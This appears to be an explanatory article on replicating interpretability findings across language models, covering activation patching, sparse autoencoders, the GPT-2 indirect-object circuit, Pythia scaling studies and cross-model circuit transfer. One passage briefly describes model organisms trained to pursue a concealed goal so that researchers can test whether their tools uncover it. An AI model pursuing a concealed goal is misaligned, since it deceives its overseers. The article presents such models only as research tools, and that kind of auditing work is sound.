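# Replicating interpretability findings across language models with shared sparse autoencoders and model organisms

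## What it means to repeat an interpretability finding

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Much of the research is on language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A typical study identifies the internal parts of one language model that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers need further experiments to find out whether similar parts do the same job in another model. Two kinds of shared material help with those experiments: published sets of sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into more readable pieces, and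 model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known trait.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

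Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then brings in information from them in proportion to those weights. The MLP works on each token's vector separately. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so later layers can all read from the running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

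An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. A feature is a property of the input or output that the model represents. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the features for the token "dog" might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so an activation further along the "animal" direction represents that property more strongly.

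A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. The well-known induction circuit, for example, continues repeated text. Suppose a passage contains "Mr Dursley", the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the passage later reaches "Mr D" again. One attention head has already recorded, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". A second head, in a later layer, uses that record to raise the score of "urs" as the next token.

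To claim that a component is part of a circuit, a researcher needs evidence of cause, and much of that evidence comes from activation patching. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the France prompt and saves the activations. Then comes the Italy prompt, for which the model gives "Rome" the higher score. Finally the researcher runs the Italy prompt again, but at a single place (say, layer 5 at the country's name) swaps in the activation saved from the France run, and lets the model finish its computation as usual. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the usual score as a difference:

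effect of the patch = F(Italy run with the patch) − F(Italy run without it)

F can be any measure of the output, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". In an invented example, F is −4 without the patch and +3 with it, so the patch has an effect of 7, and that activation evidently carried the information about which country the prompt named. If the same swap at layer 20 changes almost nothing, the later layers no longer depend on the activation at that position. A high score is evidence that one component contributes, but it doesn't show that a list of high-scoring components is a complete explanation or that every component on the list is necessary.

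Patching tests a component but doesn't show what its activations represent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps with that. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Each direction belongs to a unit called a latent, which has its own activation strength. Researchers often try to label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active.

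Researchers might make a model organism by training a model to pursue a concealed goal. They then give it to colleagues to see whether their tools can find the goal. Because the makers know the answer, they can mark the result right or wrong, which is seldom possible with an ordinary model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the term for a standard network that many groups study in depth, which is closer to its meaning in biology.

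### Reproduction and replication

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that disciplines use the two words in its title in different and sometimes contradictory ways, and proposed definitions for all disciplines. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question, each with its own data. It also defines generalizability as the extent to which a result holds in other contexts or populations.

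Interpretability fits this scheme a little awkwardly because any number of researchers can download exactly the same model, whereas two biologists can never study the same mouse in the same state. It therefore makes sense to separate reproduction from replication by whether anything has changed. Reproduction means rerunning the same analysis on the same model to see whether it gives the same numbers. Replication means testing the same claim with something changed, such as the model, the prompts or the tool, and it covers both replicability and generalizability in the committee's sense.

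A reproduction should match the original results almost exactly. When it doesn't, the cause is probably a bug, a missing setting, or an undocumented choice. A successful reproduction is useful, but it shows only that the code and model produce the published numbers. Any mistake in the original analysis's reasoning will still be there in the rerun.

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as diagnostic evidence about an earlier claim. They reject the common idea that replication means repeating a procedure to see whether the finding recurs. Suppose a team finds a circuit in one model, a second team looks for it in another model and fails, and the first team replies that different models work differently. If the first team's claim concerned only the original model, that reply is fair and the second experiment did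 not test the claim. But if the first team would have accepted a success as confirmation, it has to accept the failure as evidence too. It helps to settle which case applies before running the experiment.

A glossary in *Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology* distinguishes direct replications, which follow the original protocol as closely as possible, from conceptual replications, which test the same hypothesis by a different method. A failed replication of either kind doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong. The National Academies committee pointed out that a failure may reveal an unknown source of variation, and that the result of a replication is often best described as a degree of agreement rather than a pass or fail.

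### What a replication can change

*Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, by the cognitive scientist Trott, uses an invented finding to show how much depends on what a replication changes. To process "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", some part of a model plausibly has to attach "quick" and "brown" to "fox", and "lazy" to "dog". In the example, a researcher studies Pythia-14m, a very small open model with six layers of four attention heads each, concludes that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 do this job, and names them "noun phrase heads".

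The literal claim can't be expected to hold even in a retrained copy of the model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so heads 1 and 2 may do something else there. Several broader claims might still hold, and each kind of change tests a different one. To cover every kind of change, suppose that the researcher also trained an SAE on the model and found a latent that is active at the end of noun phrases.

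| What changes | The claim under test | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Models with this design and training data develop noun phrase heads | The heads were an accident of one training run |
| Training checkpoint | The heads form at some stage of training and stay in use | The study caught a passing stage |
| Model size | Larger models of the same design have similar heads | Larger models spread the work over more parts, or do it another way |
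| Model family | Language models in general have noun phrase heads | Something in Pythia's design or data matters, but it is unclear what |
| Prompts | The heads handle noun phrases of all kinds, "the dog with the red collar" included | The heads follow a shortcut, such as linking an adjective to the next noun |
| Discovery method | The heads matter whichever technique one uses to look for them | The result owed something to the technique |
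| SAE | The latent reflects something in the model's activations | The latent reflects how one SAE happened to divide them up |

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so a new seed yields a model trained in the same way from different starting weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from partway through training. Changing the prompt, method or SAE doesn't change the model, and a single researcher can often do it. Switching to another model family is the most ambitious test, but its failures are the hardest to interpret because architecture, training data and tokens may all differ at once. Changing the seed isolates one cause, but most developers release a finished model from only one seed at each size.

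Pythia is an exception, and Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used it for an experiment of this kind. He studied "1-back" heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At each of 16 checkpoints, he used sentences from ten English stories to measure the average share of each head's attention that went from a token to the one before it.

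Strong 1-back attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between siblings of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes, though larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and faster, and their strongest heads reached a higher peak. The heads' location varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. The finding about when these heads form therefore replicated across seeds and sizes, but the finding about which layer holds them did not replicate even between siblings.

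Trott chose 1-back heads because they are simple, and he treats them as a minimum test: if any findings generalize across models, findings about these heads should. He measured only where the heads attend and did not intervene to see what they contribute to the model's predictions. Trott thinks a shared function is the only thing strictly necessary for two circuits to count as the same.

### Why one model is not enough

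Researchers tend to study language models that are free to download and small enough to analyse in detail, whereas most concern is about the systems people use and their successors. According to Rai and colleagues, if features and circuits recur across models, lessons from toy networks can carry over to large models that nobody has examined, but otherwise every model will need a large separate effort for each task.

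Trott describes the difficulty as one of generalizing from a sample to a population. A psychologist who tests a hundred people wants to learn about people in general, and has some account of how the hundred relate to the rest. An interpretability researcher who studies GPT-2 has no such account, because nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like. The available models exist for particular research or commercial reasons, rather than to cover the range of possible models.

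The imbalance is large in research on syntax, the one area where reviewers have counted carefully. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on what language models represent about syntax, with a cut-off of July 2025. Google's BERT, from 2018, supplied 30% of the results, and the four most-studied models together supplied 62%. BERT reads a text in both directions at once, while chatbot models use only earlier tokens. Just 13% of the studies compared the two types. The review covers only grammar, and it describes the field as moving towards a broader choice of models. Even so, the papers it reviewed are mostly evidence about BERT and its relatives rather than language models in general.

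Studies also tend to use the same tasks. Patching needs carefully matched pairs of prompts, like the France and Italy pair above. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, argues that circuit discovery has stayed largely confined to a standard set of tasks because building such pairs from ordinary datasets is laborious.

This matters because papers often claim more than their evidence supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists common ways this happens, such as claiming generality from a single distribution of inputs, or writing about "the" circuit for a task without testing alternatives. For the same paper, four language models rated up to 186 claims, and they rated between a third and a half of them as stronger than their methods could support. The raters agreed only moderately, so the figure is rough. Peer review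 doesn't reliably catch the problem. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a network produced the same behaviour, and a third paper that later found each of them partly correct.

Where software can find circuits quickly, running it on each new model is surely better than guessing from a different model, but automation doesn't fully solve the problem. Trott argues that researchers would still need some account of what makes two models alike to make sense of the results. The software also needs access to the model's internals, which the companies behind the most capable systems generally don't give to outsiders, and someone still has to check the software on models where the answer is known.

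### Shared test beds

Biologists faced a version of this problem long ago. They want to know about many species, most often humans, but they work intensively on a few: the mouse, the fruit fly, the roundworm, and thale cress, a small weed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), the Wistar Institute standardised its laboratory rats in 1906, and their low variability made results easier to reproduce. With natural differences bred out, a finding from one laboratory is more likely to hold in another. Biologists also set up stock centres to supply these organisms and databases to collect what everyone has learned about them.

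Released SAEs and model organisms can play a similar part in interpretability, most immediately by reducing costs. Good SAEs take a great deal of computing power to train, and labelling their latents often means paying for access to a commercial model. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, calls these costs a barrier to reproducibility, particularly in universities. A published set lets a small group build on the work of a well-funded one. It also makes results comparable, because two teams that disagree about a latent in the same SAE are at least studying the same object. Model organisms provide a known answer to check a tool against, which ordinary models lack.

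The institutions that support replication are less developed. Lan and colleagues complain that replications, negative results and small corrections often end up in forum posts, chat servers and private correspondence, where other researchers may never find them. They propose a common platform for such results and mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to produce open replications of interpretability and AI safety work.

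Biology also shows how a shared test bed can mislead. Highly standardised animals can be less representative of the organisms they are meant to model, and some researchers now deliberately reintroduce variation. Sharkey and colleagues see a similar risk for interpretability if the field studies only its standard networks.

A hidden flaw in the shared material is harder to guard against. Researchers bred mice that lacked two genes involved in immune signalling, and attributed the animals' early retinal degeneration to the missing genes. *Ccl2, Cx3cr1 and Ccl2/Cx3cr1 chemokine deficiencies* traced the degeneration mainly to a mutation called rd8, which the mice also carried. *Light and the laboratory mouse* notes that many commercial strains of C57BL/6N, a common laboratory mouse, have the same mutation. A laboratory that repeated the original work with the same mice would have seen the same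 retinal damage and counted it as confirmation.

A shared SAE set can have a hidden flaw, like the rd8 mutation in some lab mice. If the SAEs were trained on text with very little computer code, every team that uses them may miss the model's features for code, and ten papers reporting that those features are absent would be much weaker evidence than ten independent findings. A model organism may also pick up a quirk from its special training that makes its trait unusually easy to detect, so that a tool that works on it fails on a model that acquired the same trait in another way. More studies on the same material won't expose this kind of flaw, but a second SAE, or a second organism made by a different method, might.

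## How a circuit found in one model is checked in another

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Other researchers have since looked for the same circuit in a larger GPT-2 and in a different model family, and in 2026 one group tried to predict such circuits in larger models from their counterparts in smaller ones. The circuit can therefore serve as the example for every step of the procedure.

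### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" as the next token after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is to identify the indirect object, the person who receives something. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

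They explain the behaviour as a simple procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In their account, 26 attention heads of seven types carry it out. (The "S" in one of the names stands for the subject of the sentence, here John.)

| Head type | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record where the repeated name first occurred |
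| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first "John", which detects the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last token, pick up the record of the repetition and steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
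| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if researchers disable the name movers |

Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles separately. If a name mover copies whatever it attends to, its weights should turn the activation for a name into a high score for the same name. In their simulation, the name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head. Tests like this are useful for replication because other researchers can run them on any head in any model.

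When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over. Anyone who looks for the circuit in a second model by disabling one part at a time could easily miss a part that has a substitute.

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating both names should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues added a sentence mentioning Mary again to the middle of the prompt, and GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. A second model with the same mechanism should make the same mistake, and researchers can check this without looking inside the model.

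### Checking the behaviour and preparing prompts

The first step in a replication is to confirm that the second model can do the task. When Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the circuit in GPT-2 medium, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, they found that the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in all 1,000 of their examples. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model never learned the task, so failing to find the circuit in that model would not show whether models that can do the task share a mechanism.

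Patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that has the same structure but lacks the information of interest. Wang and colleagues corrupted their sentences by using three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. Tigges and colleagues changed who gives the drink from John to Mary, which reverses the right answer. A name still occurs twice after this swap, so a head that detects only that a name is repeated, and not which one, would behave the same on both prompts and look unimportant. If a replication changes both the model and the kind of corruption, either change could explain a different result.

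The two prompts also have to line up token by token, because patching replaces an activation at a particular position. Wang and colleagues therefore used only names that GPT-2 treats as single tokens. If a model with a different vocabulary splits some of those names, the researcher has to draw up a new list. For a side experiment about capital cities, Merullo and colleagues removed countries whose names or capitals took more than one token, which left only 47.

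### Scoring components and edges

A component's score from activation patching covers every route by which it influences the output, including routes through later components. To find out which head acts on which, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. Merullo and colleagues set it out as four runs of the model on two prompts, A and B, where the question is how a "sender" head affects a "receiver" head:

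1. Run the model on A and save every activation.
2. Run it on B and save every activation.
3. Run it on B again with the sender's output from A. Hold the later components at their saved B values, except for the receiver, which recomputes its activation in response to the change.
4. Run it on B once more with the receiver's recomputed activation inserted, and measure the change in the logits.

The search works backwards from the output. Wang and colleagues first treated the logits as the receiver and found the name movers. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, the vectors that help determine where a head attends, and found the S-inhibition heads. Finally, they looked for heads that shape the information the S-inhibition heads copy, and found the duplicate token and induction heads. Merullo and colleagues searched GPT-2 medium in the same way. Both groups let the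 MLP layers recompute normally, so neither can say much about what the MLPs contribute.

All this takes many runs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the number of edges, meaning connections from one component to a later one, is far larger. Edge attribution patching replaces the separate experiments with an estimate from calculus:

estimated effect of corrupting the edge u → v = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of F at v's input)

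F is the measure of performance, such as the logit difference. The gradient is how fast F changes for a small change in each number of v's input. Suppose u's output has two numbers, which change by (2, −1) between the prompts, and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.3). The estimate is 2 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 0.3 = −1.3, so corrupting this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.3. Two forward passes and one backward pass (which computes the gradients) give all the values needed to estimate the effect of every edge.

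The estimate assumes that F changes linearly with the activation, which is often untrue for large changes. The gradient can be close to zero at the clean prompt even though replacing the whole activation would ruin the answer. Tigges and colleagues therefore used EAP-IG, a variant based on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. They accept that direct patching is more accurate, but found it too slow for analysing up to 154 checkpoints per model.

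### Cutting to a circuit and measuring faithfulness

After scoring every edge, the researcher ranks them and keeps the strongest. Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest set of edges that preserved at least 80% of the full model's performance, and considered sets ranging from one edge to 5% of all edges.

To measure what a circuit preserves, researchers disable everything outside it, usually by substituting average activations or activations from the corrupted prompt. The formula, as Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, give it, is:

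faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of performance, M is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated (disabled). If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.2 for the fully ablated model, and 3.0 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is (3.0 − 0.2) / (3.5 − 0.2) = 2.8 / 3.3, or about 0.85.

Subtracting the baseline matters more when the ablated model still does fairly well. If it had scored 2.0 in the same example, faithfulness would be 1.0 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while the plain ratio of 3.0 to 3.5 would still be 0.86. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This figure is a plain ratio, so it isn't directly comparable with a normalised score from a later paper. The type of corruption also affects the scale. If the corrupted prompts reverse the answer, m(∅) can be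 as far below zero as m(M) is above it, and then a circuit with no preference between the names has a faithfulness of 0.5.

An incomplete circuit can also score well on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit with no backup or negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. Their complete 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. The cruder circuit probably came closer in part because it left out heads that work against the right answer.

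They proposed a completeness test to catch omissions, which disables the same components in the circuit and in the full model and checks whether performance still matches. It matched when they chose components at random or disabled a whole head type. But a search for the worst case found sets of components for which the logit differences of the circuit and the full model were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even this circuit is incomplete. Tigges and colleagues write that researchers seldom run the test because it is complex and expensive. A second team's circuit may therefore be faithful and still omit heads that the second model has.

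### Deciding whether two circuits are the same

The last step is to compare the circuits using criteria that don't depend on the heads' arbitrary numbers. Trott proposes five, loosely based on how neuroscientists match cells between brains. The table applies them to the indirect-object circuit in the two GPT-2 models.

| Criterion | What it asks | GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do the components do the same job? | Yes for most types, but the negative mover differs |
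| Developmental | Do they appear at a similar point in training? | Merullo and colleagues did not examine this |
| Positional | Are they at similar depths? | Roughly: S-inhibition heads are in layers 7–8 of 12 and 12–13 of 24, with the name movers above them |
| Relational | Do they connect to other components in the same way? | Yes: repetition detectors feed S-inhibition heads, which feed the name movers |
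| Configurational | Do they occupy similar regions of weight space? | Merullo and colleagues did not examine this |

The negative mover is an exception. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads lower the score of the right name, and Wang and colleagues guessed that this protects the model from being confidently wrong. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found one active negative head. It attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John", which helps the model choose the right name, and it had the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head. Wang and colleagues had also briefly examined GPT-2 medium and suspected that it did something more complicated, since some of the heads that affected its output didn't attend to the names. The fuller analysis suggests that the circuit is the same except for the role of the negative head.

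Trott treats the criteria other than function as further evidence. Induction heads are his best example of a recurring component. Models of many sizes have them, at similar relative depths and with a similar connection to a previous-token head, and they develop at similar times. The 1-back heads in his Pythia experiment met the developmental criterion. A single curve fitted to all four sizes accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's 1-back attention over training, and larger models matched each other more closely than smaller ones did. The heads did much worse on the positional criterion, so it seems wise to search every layer of a second model, not only the layer where the first study found its heads.

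### Pythia models over 300 billion tokens

Tigges and colleagues ran the most systematic of these early comparisons. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over a training run of 300 billion tokens, and tracked only behaviour in models with up to 12 billion. They used four simple tasks: identifying the indirect object of a sentence, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing the year a war ended so that it falls after the year it began, and making a verb agree with its subject. Each task had either 70 or 200 examples.

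The models learned a given task after seeing similar amounts of text, and above a certain size, larger models didn't learn it faster. The attention heads that perform the task appeared at about the same time as the behaviour. Name-mover heads, for instance, emerged after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes.

Individual heads kept changing after that. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which specialised in successors (such as "12" after "11"), lost that behaviour late in training, just as a head in a later layer gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed level throughout.

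Tigges and colleagues measured each step of the indirect-object circuit separately to find out whether the procedure stayed the same while the heads changed. They disabled the heads claimed to carry out a step, then divided the effect by the effect of disabling every head that could influence the same stage. The resulting share was generally above 50% at every tested checkpoint after the circuit had formed, and above 70% for the final step. They found no sudden change of procedure in any of the models, which ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

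The replication was close but imperfect. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads, unlike those in the larger models. Pythia's versions of the negative heads lowered the score of the wrong name, as they do in GPT-2 medium but not in GPT-2 small. Larger models also needed larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and the number of components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks.

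This is good evidence that the steps of a simple procedure can stay the same when the heads that perform them change. It is less clear how far this extends, because all Pythia models share a design and a training set, which makes them about as likely to agree as models of different sizes can be. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can learn, and they think it quite possible that there would be less agreement on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

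### Chinchilla and the problem of scale

For harder tasks there may be no small model to start from. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions. Given five worked examples, Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 26%, about what guessing would achieve, but 32% when it was scored on the text of the answers instead of their letters. The smaller model apparently had some of the knowledge but couldn't connect an answer to its letter.

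Lieberum and colleagues looked for the components in Chinchilla that directly raise the score of the correct letter. The model has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, but 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. These included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its score.

The researchers only partly worked out how these heads pick the letter. The heads seemed to use something like a position in a list ("the third item"), which explained their behaviour on ordinary questions but only part of their behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

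Lieberum and colleagues showed that the methods work at 70 billion parameters, but they didn't compare the circuit with one in a smaller model. There was probably none to compare, since the smaller Chinchilla models failed the task. The study therefore doesn't show that procedures persist as models grow, though Shao and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do. The study also hasn't led to much similar work. Shao and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most circuit discovery still used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

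### Heads that serve several tasks

Merullo and colleagues' second reason for moving to GPT-2 medium was to learn whether its indirect-object heads were also used in other tasks. In their second task, Colored Objects, a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the pencil's colour. GPT-2 small was poor at this. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

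The comparison used the most important 2% of heads for each task. The two sets contained 32 distinct heads, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. The circuits differed in the middle, where the colour task used three "content gatherer" heads, which bring in information about the object in question, instead of the indirect-object task's three S-inhibition heads and negative mover. Unrelated tasks shared much less. Only 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for completing a year also served the indirect-object task.

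Merullo and colleagues ran a more demanding test using the colour task's errors. The three S-inhibition heads were active on this task but spread their attention over all the colours. If these heads do a general job, directing them at the wrong colours should improve the answers. When the researchers forced them and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7% with no new mistakes. Changing only the S-inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. The name movers also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the account of GPT-2 small. The researchers supplied the right answer by choosing where the heads should attend, so the higher accuracy doesn't measure the model's own ability. It does show that the connection between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers works on very different text.

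The two tasks shared fewer important heads in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each task and found five in common in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, several heads in XL behaved as name movers on both tasks. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so the number of shared heads becomes a less reliable measure of whether the model uses the same procedure for both tasks.

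### Predicting a circuit from a smaller model

If small and large models use similar procedures, researchers might be able to predict a large model's circuit from a small one's. Shao and colleagues built Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA) to try this. It starts with a list of importance scores, one for each attention head and MLP in the smaller "source" model. A learned table of weights, W, converts these into scores for the components of the larger "target" model:

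predicted target scores = source scores × W

For Meta's Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, that means turning 528 scores into 700. Training W involves four steps:

1. Convert each predicted score into a number between 0 and 1, called the component's mask value.
2. Run the target model on a corrupted prompt, but set each component's activation to a mixture: mask × clean activation + (1 − mask) × corrupted activation. A component with a mask value of 0.9 is therefore nearly restored to its clean state.
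3. Compare the resulting probabilities for the next token with those from the clean prompt.
4. Adjust W to reduce the mismatch plus a penalty on the average mask value.

The mismatch in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Without the penalty, W could restore every component. W is trained without a correct circuit for the target model, using only whether restoring the chosen components brings back the clean behaviour.

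Shao and colleagues scored each prediction by ranking the target model's components, keeping a growing share of them, and averaging faithfulness over all circuit sizes. A random W scores about 0.25 rather than 0 because any ranking recovers the full model once it includes every component. They compared DFA with direct attribution, which computes the importance scores on the target model itself.

Direct attribution averaged 0.38 over six tasks on the step from 1 to 3 billion parameters in Llama-3, while DFA averaged 0.44 even when W had been trained only on the other five tasks. However, direct attribution did badly on some of these tasks. On addition it scored 0.26, barely above random, while DFA scored 0.51. DFA's advantage on addition may be due as much to the weak comparison as to the transfer.

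Several controls suggest that W learns a real correspondence between the two models' components. Matching components by relative depth alone scored 0.25 on every task, and shuffling the columns of W after training reduced the task scores to between 0.25 and 0.30. Shuffling the source model's component scores usually reduced the task scores by a similar amount. The exception was ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where the task score was still 0.40 after shuffling, compared with 0.47 without it. Most of the gain on that task apparently didn't depend on which source components mattered.

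Transfer is much weaker for other pairs of models. The table shows results on a simple multiple-choice task, using the best DFA score for each pair. Shao and colleagues calculate recovery by dividing DFA's score by direct attribution's score, so even a random W gives a recovery above zero. The last column subtracts the random score from both scores, using the rounded figures they published. Qwen-2.5 is a model family from Alibaba.

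| Source and target (parameters) | DFA | Direct attribution | Published recovery | Recovery above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

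Scores above 1 are possible because a circuit can outperform the full model when it leaves out components that hurt performance. After the correction, almost nothing transfers between two of the three Qwen pairs. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread a computation over more components, and that Qwen's importance scores may be noisier. The method still requires work for the target model. Training W for use on a new task took about 31,000 to 65,000 examples, so the method saves effort only if the same W is then used for many tasks.

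The appendix includes the indirect-object task on the same two GPT-2 models that Merullo and colleagues compared. Direct attribution found a highly faithful circuit in GPT-2 medium, with a score of 1.42. DFA's prediction from GPT-2 small scored 0.22 when W was trained on this task and 0.25 when it was trained on the others, which is no better than chance. Merullo and colleagues had found nearly all the same types of head in GPT-2 medium as in GPT-2 small by patching the larger model directly. A failed DFA prediction is therefore poor evidence that the larger model lacks the circuit.

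## Why the same task can yield different circuits

Circuits vary a lot even when the model and task stay the same, so a mismatch between the circuits reported in studies of two different models doesn't necessarily come from the models. A researcher can get a different circuit by rewording the prompts, using a harder version of the task, counting different parts of the model as components, disabling those components in a different way, or switching the algorithm used to find the circuit.

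Most of the comparisons below use Jaccard overlap, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 70 edges have an overlap of 70/130, or 0.54.

### Rewording the prompt

Indirect-object sentences can name the two people in either order. When John is the giver, the answer is Mary, who is named first in "When Mary and John" and second in "When John and Mary". A circuit averaged over both orders can't show whether the model treats them differently.

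In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) therefore traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the score of the right answer. Wherever a head attends from one token to another, the method splits the activations there into contributions from earlier components, each along one direction that the head's weights respond to. It removes the most influential contributions until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called signals, become the circuit's edges, and the method repeats the process at the heads that sent them. ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts.

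The prompts covered both name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small groups based on wording. A team that compared the two models using differently worded prompts could therefore mistake an effect of wording for a difference between models.

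Both groups in GPT-2 small include head 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9), one of the name movers, but it receives very different signals in each, which a comparison of heads alone would miss. In the prompt "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to". Head 9.9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly". This can't work when the answer is the first name, and the head relies instead on vaguer cues about parallel structure.

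The labels are less certain than the grouping, which doesn't depend on them. A language model wrote each label, and another test checked whether the label fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text. Labels passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M, and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

Franco and colleagues also used Gemma-2 2B to compare circuits for the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits differed more between less closely related languages, with a correlation of 0.80 or 0.84 depending on the measure of relatedness. Results were similar in mGPT, a multilingual model, where the circuits for different languages shared many components but often used different signals. Four languages make only six pairs, so the correlations are tentative.

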